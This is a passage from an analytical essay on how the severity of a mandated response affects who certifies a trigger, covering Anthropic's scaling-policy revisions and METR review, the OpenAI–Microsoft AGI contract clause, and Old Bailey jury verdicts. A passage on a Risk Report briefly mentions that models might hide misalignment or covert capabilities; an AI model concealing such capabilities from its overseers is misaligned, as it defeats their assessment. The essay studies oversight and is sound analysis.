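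The next thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, were far more demanding because they implied protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. In early 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

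To illustrate the difficulty, Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which calls its top security level, SL5, "currently not possible". The comparison is a little unfair to the old policy, because the policy's stated minimum was ASL-4 security, which Williams and Freund equate with RAND's lower level, SL4. However, the policy had warned that AI R&D-5 might need more than the minimum.

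### Pressure on the company's own findings

Declaring that a model had crossed either line could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic and, in Karnofsky's view, of little benefit to the public. He reports feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wished the pressure were not there.

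In the contest model, a pause has a very high cost C and a low benefit B, because rivals would have kept building while Anthropic paused. The model predicts that hardly anyone would fight for certification. It also assumes two visible sides, but here the people who might have pressed for a finding and the people who dreaded it all worked for Anthropic.

Karnofsky's account deserves weight because he was there and it reflects badly on his own employer's rule. But he had been pushing for the change for about a year and cited the pressure as one of his arguments for it. His statement that the calls were reasonable is also hard to check, since nobody outside Anthropic had the final say on them.

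On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in the change log on its policy page that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Yet the required response to AI R&D-4 was fairly mild, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security and had promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

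If only the severity of the immediate response mattered, the company had little reason to withhold this finding. The finding may simply have been correct. Certifying AI R&D-4 might also have made AI R&D-5, and the pause that came with it, look much closer.

### What version 3.0 dropped and added

Two weeks later, on 24 February, version 3.0 removed the promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable. It made protection against state-backed theft a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic would promote but could not promise to meet alone. It also replaced AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 with a single threshold for automated research, and dropped the commitment to the written safety case that AI R&D-4 had required. ASL-3 protections stayed in place.

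The new version added Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and must explain why the company believes the benefits justify going ahead. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but is not bound to meet. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it reached that goal in October, almost three months early.

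Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains a conditional pause, in an appendix. The company will delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor at that level can make such an argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either case applies.

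| Version | Effective date | Main changes to the trigger, the response or the certifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First capability levels, with the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replication threshold becomes a checkpoint; exception for competitors widens |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds CBRN-4; splits the AI research threshold into two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security |
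| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the pause; adds Risk Reports and the Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the automated research threshold; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic consults on the policy, request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
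| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the automated research threshold again; lets the company show unredacted Risk Reports to fewer staff |

Version 3.4 appears to be current, although Anthropic told investors in early November that it might rewrite the policy, according to *Anthropic* (2026), a daily news briefing from Ghosts in the Machine.

Anthropic kept changing the automated research threshold after it removed the pause rule. A company can meet the threshold if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year, they would have to improve 81-fold (9 × 9). Version 3.1 specified that the rate of AI progress itself had to double, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 excluded the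 case where progress is steady but would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

Both changes made the threshold harder to meet than it would have been under a looser reading. The threat of a pause cannot explain them well, because by then meeting the threshold would have led to a pause only in unusual circumstances. Anthropic's explanation, that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", is more convincing. Apparently, people will keep disputing an ambiguous trigger even when little depends on it.

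### Why Risk Reports might be more honest

Karnofsky argues that it is easier to be honest in a Risk Report because no excessive penalty follows from its conclusions. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to argue in its reports that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards were good enough, and an author who concluded otherwise could have halted the company's work. A Risk Report only has to describe the level of risk. This separates the finding of fact from any duty to act on it, a form of decoupling that the American government has also used with findings of genocide.

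The format does let Anthropic express doubt. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It gives four supporting arguments, two of which support only the weaker conclusion "somewhat unlikely". It also lists as a limitation that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Readers can therefore see the estimate of danger separately from the decision to proceed.

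Even without the pause, Anthropic still has some reasons to play down a risk. Investors, customers and regulators read these reports. If Anthropic decides to proceed partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. If a model crosses the automated research threshold and the public report is heavily redacted, an outside reviewer must examine it. The penalty for an alarming conclusion is now much smaller, so Karnofsky's argument implies only that the temptation to play down risks has shrunk.

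### The case against the change

Many critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Some critics recalled Anthropic employees assuring them that the policy bound the company, and others said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that the published text included the exception for competitors, but he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

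A harder problem with that defence is that a commitment is worth little if a company can withdraw it as soon as it becomes burdensome. Mowshowitz notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. That is true of the original ones, but CBRN-4 and the separate AI R&D-5 threshold date from March 2025, two months after he joined full time to work on the policy. Anthropic dropped both less than a year after writing them, which is a reason to put less trust in its current commitments.

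Critics also regret losing the pause as a public alarm. A company that gives up revenue and lets its rivals catch up shows that it believes its own warning, whereas publishing a report requires almost no sacrifice. Williams and Freund think that a pause could have spurred other companies and governments to act, and that a Risk Report describing the danger as unacceptable while justifying the model's release will not. The sacrifice involved in a pause makes a finding hard to reach, but it also makes the finding persuasive, a benefit of severity that the contest model leaves out.

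Karnofsky doubts the alarm would have worked. He expects a long period in which Anthropic can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince others that they are dangerous either. He thinks a company that paused then would seem to be crying wolf, and some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. The ASL-3 episode supports his expectation that the evidence would be inconclusive, since the trial left the risk unclear. His prediction about how governments and rivals would react remains untested. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and in November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

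The most important objection to Karnofsky's conclusion is that if pressure keeps people inside a company from judging its models fairly when a pause depends on the answer, someone else should do the judging. Making the response milder protects the judgement but gives up the safety the response was meant to provide. Many insiders also own shares in the company, so their conflict of interest is personal as well as institutional. Anthropic partly agrees, stating in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate.

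Anthropic answers that no established organisation does this certification work yet. Williams and Freund respond that Anthropic could help create one by committing to work with it. But an outside certifier would not be enough on its own, because a company with a voluntary policy could still drop the rule after an unwelcome finding. The company would also have to lack the power to drop it. The certifier would then face the lawyers and lobbyists that a severe response attracts, and it would depend on the company for most of its evidence.

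Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They had always thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so losing the promise worried them less than it worried others. They also thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company would not follow. They still worry that Anthropic largely assesses itself, and that other companies, eleven of which have adopted similar frameworks, will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

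### The outside review and the November finding

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the first substantial test of the new system. It received a private version of the August Risk Report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

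This is a mixed result for the idea that a mild response produces an honest finding. The risk estimate held up under outside scrutiny, but the finding about the threshold was open to question months after the old pause rule had ended. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz reports METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is a doubling, so the best estimate was almost exactly at the threshold, and honest assessors could have disagreed about whether it had been met.

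METR's review also shows how much a reviewer's independence depends on the company under review. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers could not check much of the reasoning. The review was also only advisory, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final determination.

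On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet the automated research threshold, a warning missing from its filing a week earlier. On 9 November, it published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The assessment and the announcement are compatible, but they leave room to dispute whether Mythos 5.2 now needs the outside review that the policy requires for a model that meets the threshold.

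Anthropic thus certified a threshold based on a forecast, nine months after removing the pause that would once have followed. The severity claim predicts this, but the case is weak evidence for it, because the definition had changed three times since the old policy and the models had become much more capable. METR had also published its doubts five days earlier, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Misleading investors carries legal risk, while an announcement that AI is speeding up the company's research may attract them, so Anthropic might have had reasons to certify that were unrelated to the milder response.

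### Competition or severity

Anthropic's main stated reason for dropping the pause was competition. In the policy, it describes a collective action problem in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if a careful one stopped. It also said in its announcement that the thresholds had proved ambiguous and that the political climate had turned against regulation. Karnofsky mainly cites design flaws in the old policy, which he says include distorting risk assessment.

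The effects of competition and severity are hard to separate in this case. Karnofsky allows that slowing down might be a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to slow down too, even though an industry-wide pause would cost more in total. His position suggests that much of the reluctance to pause came from the fear of falling behind.

The contrast between the thresholds suggests otherwise. In May 2025, rivals were competing just as hard, the evidence was just as ambiguous, and the same two offices were responsible for the decision. Anthropic still activated ASL-3, and the "enormous" pressure Karnofsky describes concerned the levels above it. The biggest difference was the severity of the required response. Competition probably explains much of why a pause would have been so damaging, and the prospect of that damage explains why people at Anthropic felt pushed to deny that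 a model had reached the threshold.

There is no public evidence that pressure to avoid a pause changed any finding about whether a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic would have borne the losses from a pause and also controlled the policy, so it was able to change the rule, and it did so before any model had clearly reached the higher thresholds.

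## The OpenAI and Microsoft contract clause on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI and Microsoft wrote a trigger into a contract that neither could change alone, whereas Anthropic could drop its pause rule without anyone else's consent. From 2019 to 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If OpenAI's board declared that it had done so, Microsoft would lose its rights to later models.

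OpenAI began as a non-profit with the mission of making AGI benefit everyone. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that in 2019, when OpenAI needed money for computing power, it proposed to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, the AGI condition was probably easy to agree to at the time.

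AGI was the trigger, OpenAI's board was the certifier, and Microsoft's loss of rights was the mandated response. A training pause would hurt almost everyone, but this response would have moved value from Microsoft to OpenAI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI too early, and Microsoft had a reason to deny it. In the contest model, when both sides have equal stakes and those stakes rise together, they put more resources into the dispute but certification does not become less likely. However, the model assumes that neither side is also the certifier.

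### The definition and the profit test

The definition is the best-documented part of the clause. The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). This nearly matches the wording in OpenAI's 2018 charter. Reuters points out that the definition leaves open how to put an economic value on many jobs, and whether anyone could apply the test before the system was in wide use.

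The board's power to cut Microsoft off from future models is also well supported by GeekWire's examination of more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. The evidence for the profit test is less direct. In December 2024, the news site The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the documents, a 2023 agreement treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total.

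A Microsoft memo makes that figure more plausible. In January 2023 the company told its board that its target return on a $13 billion investment was $92 billion, California Insider reported from the trial. From 2025, the target would rise with inflation plus 20% a year until OpenAI met it. At that rate it would double in about four years, so if the profit test followed the target, the profit needed to trigger the clause was rising every year.

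OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. The test depended on whether a system could generate $100 billion in profits. That is a forecast, and a company can make an optimistic forecast while it is still losing money. A test that required $100 billion in actual profits would have ruled out a declaration for many years.

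In 2025, Wired reported two more terms, citing unnamed sources. The first barred Microsoft from unreasonably disputing a finding that OpenAI had passed the profit test, so Microsoft would have been under pressure to justify any objection to an optimistic forecast. The second limited Microsoft's own work on AGI. OpenAI (2025) indirectly confirmed this limit in October, when it announced that Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI independently.

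A source told The Information that Microsoft would have access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with reports that OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access at any time.

### Arguments before any declaration

OpenAI never declared AGI under the contract, so Microsoft had no declaration to contest. Instead, the companies argued over what AGI meant and who could declare that OpenAI had achieved it.

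OpenAI had a scale of five levels of AI progress, the highest being AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Fortune (2024) asked which level counted as AGI and found no clear answer. Wired later reported that OpenAI had held back an internal paper on the five levels, partly because publishing it could complicate a declaration of AGI. TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause* reported that the paper was central to the two companies' negotiations. The concern makes sense, because Microsoft could have cited a published scale to dispute a declaration. If OpenAI had rated a model at level three, it would have struggled to explain a month later why the same model was AGI.

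If Wired's sources were right, the stakes discouraged OpenAI from publishing research that would have made the trigger easier to judge. That would be more damaging than a dispute over a single finding, because it leaves everyone with a worse way to judge whether AGI has been reached. But OpenAI's other publications count against the reported motive. In March 2025 it wrote that it now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". That view makes it harder to justify declaring AGI on a particular day, so a company protecting its freedom to do so would have had good reason not to publish it either.

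Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI's board would declare AGI prematurely. It could have sued OpenAI for bad faith, according to Windows Central, but a lawsuit might have taken years. Unlike a developer contesting a training halt, Microsoft would not have gained from the delay. The board's declaration would have taken effect automatically, so Microsoft could have lost access to new models for those years unless a court suspended it.

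Both chief executives disparaged the idea of AGI in public. In February 2025, Satya Nadella of Microsoft said that a company awarding itself an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He preferred to judge AI by whether the world economy grew by 10%, a test OpenAI was unlikely to pass soon. His view suited Microsoft's interests. That August, Sam Altman of OpenAI called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. His company stood to gain from declaring AGI, so financial interest explains his remark less well than Nadella's.

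The companies' bankers provide a clearer example of estimates that differed by client. During talks over OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion. Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion, GeekWire found in the court filings. A low valuation would probably have supported a larger stake for Microsoft. The banks may have had honest reasons to differ, but they differed even though they were using established valuation methods, and no established method exists for recognising AGI.

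People with no money at stake would also have argued about AGI. Google DeepMind's researchers had published a very different scale of AI progress, and Fortune noted that AI researchers did not all accept OpenAI's definition. The term's ambiguity is enough to explain most of the public disagreement. Only the held-back paper and the fear of a premature declaration need the contract to explain them, and the reports of both rely on unnamed sources.

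### The October 2025 revision

OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. An investment led by SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of 2025. Under the 2019 agreement, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to make the change. Microsoft agreed, and the companies renegotiated many terms, including the AGI clause.

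The new agreement changed the certifier by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. It also made the response much less severe, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".

A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, unless that access had already expired in 2030. OpenAI was sending Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters, and that revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, so the revenue share alone was worth about $4 billion a year. Microsoft also now owned about 27% of OpenAI, so as a shareholder it would have recovered part of anything it lost through a declaration.

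A declaration would have benefited Microsoft in one small way. Until OpenAI declared AGI, any model Microsoft built towards AGI with OpenAI's technology had to stay within a limit on computing power. The limit was far above what the leading models of the time used, so it gave Microsoft little reason to want a declaration soon.

In OpenAI's account, OpenAI declares that it has built AGI and the panel verifies the declaration, though GeekWire describes the panel as making the declaration itself. If OpenAI's account is right, the panel could have blocked a false declaration but could not have acted if OpenAI built AGI and kept quiet. This was a reasonable design for a contract in which the main worry was that OpenAI would declare too early. A panel for AI emergencies would need the power to open a case itself, because the developer would usually prefer to stay silent.

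The companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. Within about a week, The Decoder complained that the process had no public standards or independent oversight. If OpenAI had declared that it had achieved AGI, the first dispute might well have been over the panel's membership.

The same agreement created the panel and extended the licence, so nobody can tell which change did more to calm the dispute. To separate their effects, the companies would have had to create the panel while a declaration still cut Microsoft off from later models, or extend the licence while OpenAI's board still decided alone. The restructuring and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services make the comparison even harder.

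Late in 2025, Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that it had not changed the world much, but OpenAI made no formal declaration. Altman may have been speaking loosely, or he may have found the claim easy to make because saying it on a podcast had no effect under the contract. The remark is little evidence of how the panel would have worked, because nobody ever asked the panel to verify anything.

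### How the clause ended

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding that included a large investment from Amazon, Microsoft's rival in cloud computing. Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that day that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged, but the clause was gone from their contract two months later.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
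|---|---|---|
| Finding of AGI | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | No role in the announced terms |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |

The announcement by OpenAI (2026) on 27 April says that the revenue share will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but it does not mention AGI. Both Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft, took the quoted phrase to mean that the clause no longer applied.

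The companies replaced the trigger with dates and a cap on the revenue share. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap at $38 billion and projects that OpenAI will reach it around 2028. Accountants may still disagree about what counts as revenue, but they can settle that without defining artificial general intelligence.

Other industries have kept large stakes and changed the trigger instead. Catastrophe bonds pay out after disasters such as hurricanes, and vague terms in some early ones led to bitter disputes, including a five-year legal fight after a storm in 2008. Reuters reports that the market has since moved towards triggers anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. This is evidence against severity being the main cause of disputes, because the sums at risk remained huge. It also helps to explain why OpenAI and Microsoft gave up on their trigger, since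 there is no comparable way to measure AGI.

Fear of a dispute over AGI was probably only one reason for the change. OpenAI wanted to sell its models through Amazon and other cloud companies, which Microsoft's exclusive rights prevented. In exchange for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resold, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have had trouble valuing a company whose payments to Microsoft might stop when a panel reached a decision. OpenAI gave predictability as a reason for the new terms. A severe response to a vague trigger can therefore burden both sides even if nobody invokes it.

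The partnership has since become looser but more lucrative. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft was building its own frontier models by June 2026. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI still brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue, about 11% of its total, in the quarter that ended in September. AGI may also remain a trigger in other deals. The Information reported that part of Amazon's investment could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI, which would give OpenAI a new reason to say it had achieved AGI.

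The 2026 agreement also removed what remained of the original safeguard. In 2019 OpenAI had offered to license only technology that fell short of AGI, but Microsoft now has rights to its models until 2032, however capable they become. The public, which OpenAI's mission was supposed to serve, was not represented in the negotiations. This trigger was harder to remove than Anthropic's pause because removing it required a second party's consent. But that requirement protects a rule only while the second party wants to keep it, and Microsoft had strong reasons to want this one removed.

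## English juries and the death penalty

In both AI cases, the definition or the certifier changed along with the response, so the effect of severity is hard to isolate. Nineteenth-century England came much closer to a controlled experiment. It ended the death penalty for one offence after another, while juries at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, continued to decide whether the defendant had committed the crime.

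The crime was the trigger, the jury was the certifier, and the sentence was the mandated response. By the early 1800s more than 200 offences, including shoplifting, carried the death penalty. The judge passed sentence, so jurors who thought death too harsh could only change the verdict, or convict and recommend mercy.

### Convictions after abolition

Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) studied Old Bailey records from 1772 to 1871 in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* and found that juries convicted more often when punishments became milder. A before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because London gained a professional police force and its courts adopted the presumption of innocence during the same decades. For the death penalty, they therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that a reform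 affected.

Suppose the conviction rate for housebreaking rose from 60% to 75% after it stopped being a capital offence, while the rate for offences with unchanged penalties rose from 60% to 66%. The method would attribute 9 of the 15 percentage points to abolition and the other 6 to whatever was affecting all trials.

The comparison covered 1803 to 1871. Sixteen offences lost the death penalty at various dates, including shoplifting in 1820, forgery in 1832, burglary in 1837 and rape in 1841. Nine others, including murder (always capital) and manslaughter (never capital), kept the same status throughout. The method works only if conviction rates in both groups would have followed the same trend without the reforms. Hjalmarsson said in a podcast interview (Probable Causation, *Episode 31*, 2020) that these rates had moved in parallel before the reforms. Leaving out any single offence made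 little difference to the results.

*Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (Denteh and Kédagni, 2022) re-analysed five of the offences, all of which stopped being punishable by death in 1832. The results are close to the original ones, but they come from the same records, so they are not independent confirmation.

| Change after abolition, in percentage points | All 16 offences (Bindler and Hjalmarsson) | Five offences from 1832 (Denteh and Kédagni) |
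|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | +7.6 | +6.6 |
| Guilty of the original charge | +15.9 | +16.6 |
| Guilty of a lesser charge, among those convicted | −15.3 | −15.4 |
| Recommended for mercy, among those convicted | −6.0 | −5.0 |

The evidence that convictions on the original charge increased is strong, but the increase in convictions on any charge is less certain. That increase is not statistically significant for the five offences and is only narrowly significant for all 16. The usual test can overstate significance with only 25 offences to compare, and under a stricter test, the chance of a difference this large was 11% if abolition had no effect.

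The American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018) gives a much larger number, stating that abolition raised the chance of conviction on any charge by 22 percentage points. This is almost certainly the effect for violent and sexual offences alone. Hjalmarsson gives a 37% increase for those offences, which equals 22 points if the conviction rate was about 59%, a plausible rate for violent crime at the time. Across all offences, the 7.6 points amount to an increase of about 11%.

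Conviction rates stayed higher in the years after each legal reform, so juries were not just reacting to news of the change.

The dates of the reforms are slightly uncertain. The original study dated each reform from the first year without a death sentence, so it probably counted some trials held under the new law as pre-reform trials. Denteh and Kédagni calculate that, if such errors were unrelated to the verdicts, the true increase in convictions on the original charge could be as high as 18.9 points instead of 16.6.

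### Partial verdicts

For property crimes, abolishing the death penalty raised the chance of conviction on the original charge by 21%. The chance of conviction on any charge rose by only 2%, which was not statistically significant. Before abolition, juries had often convicted thieves of a less serious crime than the one charged.

Jurors could easily spare a thief from hanging because many thefts were capital only if the goods were worth more than a fixed sum, such as five shillings. If they believed that a man had stolen a ten-shilling watch but did not want him hanged, they could find that he had stolen a watch worth four shillings. Historians call this a partial verdict, in which the jury accepts that the theft happened and disputes only the value of the goods.

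The legal definition of a capital offence determined how reluctant juries could avoid a death sentence. In theft cases, they could understate the value of the stolen goods and convict on a lesser charge. Violent crimes rarely involved a figure that jurors could adjust. A jury could reduce murder to manslaughter, but most violent offences had no lesser equivalent, so jurors who wanted to spare the defendant had to acquit. Abolishing the death penalty therefore sharply increased convictions on any charge for violent crime but hardly increased them for theft.

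Across all offences, the two kinds of avoidance were about equally common. Of the 15.9-point increase in convictions on the original charge, 7.6 points came from defendants whom juries would otherwise have acquitted and 8.3 points from defendants whom they would have convicted of a lesser offence.

An AI trigger with a numerical limit would let its certifier avoid the mandated response in the same way. The *AI Kill Switch Act* sets its trigger at $100 million in damage, so an agency that wanted to avoid a shutdown could accept that the incident happened but estimate the damage at $95 million. A low estimate is easier to defend than a denial, so a numerical limit probably makes evasion more common. But a low estimate does less harm to the record than a denial, since everyone can still learn that the incident occurred.

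Some of the acquittals may have been reasonable, because a careful juror should want stronger proof when a mistake would kill an innocent person. This defense works less well for partial verdicts. Doubt about whether the defendant took the watch is a reason to acquit, but it is no reason to lower the watch's value. Unless that value was close to the limit, the jury was misstating it to avoid the penalty.

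Juries could also object honestly by convicting on the full charge and recommending mercy. They did this more often when the penalty was death, and the rate fell by 6 points after abolition. Many still preferred a partial verdict, presumably because a recommendation left the decision to someone else. Letting an AI certifier attach a plea for leniency to its finding would probably not keep the finding accurate unless the plea could influence the response.

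### The halt to transportation in 1776

The study's second test used a smaller change in punishment. Before the American Revolution, judges sentenced about 70% of convicts to transportation, usually seven years in the American colonies. The colonies stopped taking convicts in 1776. People convicted of non-capital crimes went to prison or to prison ships on the Thames instead, which Bindler and Hjalmarsson treat as a milder punishment. Juries then became about 5 percentage points more likely to convict for these crimes.

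An advantage of this test is that the change had nothing to do with crime or juries. Parliament might have chosen which offences to reform partly because of how juries treated them, but the colonists rebelled for other reasons. However, almost every offence was eligible for transportation, so the test had no good comparison group, and the war could have affected verdicts in other ways.

The resumption of transportation also fits the severity claim poorly. From the late 1780s, judges could send convicts to Australia, a longer and more dangerous journey to a harsher place, so convictions should have fallen by at least as much as they had risen. They fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. The new penalty may have seemed unreal at first, because for several years judges had sentenced convicts to transportation with nowhere to send them. Even so, the evidence from 1776 is much weaker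 than the evidence from abolition.

### Changes in who stood trial

Conviction rates could have risen because the mix of cases changed rather than because jurors behaved differently. *The Persistence of the Criminal Justice Gender Gap* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2019) explains that a case reached an Old Bailey jury only if a victim reported it, a magistrate brought charges and a grand jury found enough evidence for a trial. Any of these people might have been more willing to act once the defendant's life was no longer at risk. If the extra cases were weaker than the old ones, they would have lowered the conviction rate, and the true effect on jurors would be larger than the estimate.

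In their 2018 study, Bindler and Hjalmarsson checked whether the number of cases jumped when an offence stopped being capital. They found no clear change, but this is weak evidence that there was none. Their estimates ranged from 33 fewer cases a year to 37 more, depending on how they allowed for long-term trends, and the average offence had only about 70 jury trials a year. The best-fitting versions showed a change of five cases or fewer, but with wide margins of error.

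They also searched the trial transcripts for words such as "witness" and "police" to gauge how good the evidence was. These words became no more common after abolition, and perhaps slightly less. The measure is crude, especially for trials that averaged about eight minutes, but it does not support the idea that prosecutors were bringing stronger cases.

Guilty pleas are another possible source of error. Few defendants pleaded guilty before 1827, but about 30% did by 1850. These defendants never faced a jury, and the evidence against them was probably stronger than average. Their absence from jury trials should have made juries convict less often, but juries convicted more often.

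### The arrival of defence lawyers

The most serious rival explanation is the Prisoners' Counsel Act of 1836. Until then, defence lawyers could address the jury in misdemeanour cases but not in felony cases. Most felonies had at some point been capital, so the Act changed trials mainly for the offences that were losing the death penalty. Difference-in-differences can remove the influence of the new police force, which affected everyone, but it cannot fully remove the influence of the Act, which affected one group more than the other.

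McCannon and Porreca (2022), in *The Right to Counsel*, compared felonies with misdemeanours in the same records and found that the Act raised felony convictions by about 3%, an increase they had not expected. They suggest that jurors had been reluctant to convict people who had no proper chance to defend themselves, and felt freer to do so once trials seemed fair. Convictions rose by a similar amount for defendants who still had no lawyer, which fits that explanation.

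An effect of 3% is far too small to explain the 37% increase for violent and sexual offences, or the 21% increase in convictions of thieves on the original charge. Abolition may even explain part of the 3%, since burglary and robbery stopped being capital offences in 1837, the year after the Act. However, McCannon and Porreca report that the effect did not depend on how harsh the punishment was.

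Two other rival explanations for disputes over AI triggers also fit the Old Bailey cases poorly. Ambiguous evidence cannot explain why verdicts changed when the penalty did, unless the evidence changed at the same time, and the transcripts show no sign of that. Abolition also did not replace a dependent certifier with an independent one, since juries still consisted of property-owning men. Nearly three-quarters of the cases were property crimes, so jurors' own interests, if anything, favoured convicting thieves, but many jurors avoided doing so when the thief might hang.

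### Modern jurors and prosecutors

Researchers have also tested the idea on mock juries, in which volunteers judge invented or simplified cases. In *A re-examination of the acquittal biasing effect of offence seriousness*, Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller-Johnson (2023) asked 118 people eligible for jury service to judge defendants accused of more or less serious crimes. Participants thought defendants facing more serious charges were less likely to have committed the crime, but the seriousness of the charge did not significantly affect their verdicts or how they understood "beyond reasonable doubt".

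A reasonable certifier would instead raise its standard of proof and leave its estimate of what happened unchanged. If officials behave like these volunteers, the severity of the mandated response would influence even a published probability estimate.

However, the experiment is only a loose test of the severity claim because it varied the crime, not the punishment. Serious crimes are rarer, so it may be sensible to think any given person less likely to have committed one. With 118 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect on verdicts. Hjalmarsson is sceptical of mock juries in general, because the volunteers are often unrepresentative, the cases are simple and nobody goes to prison.

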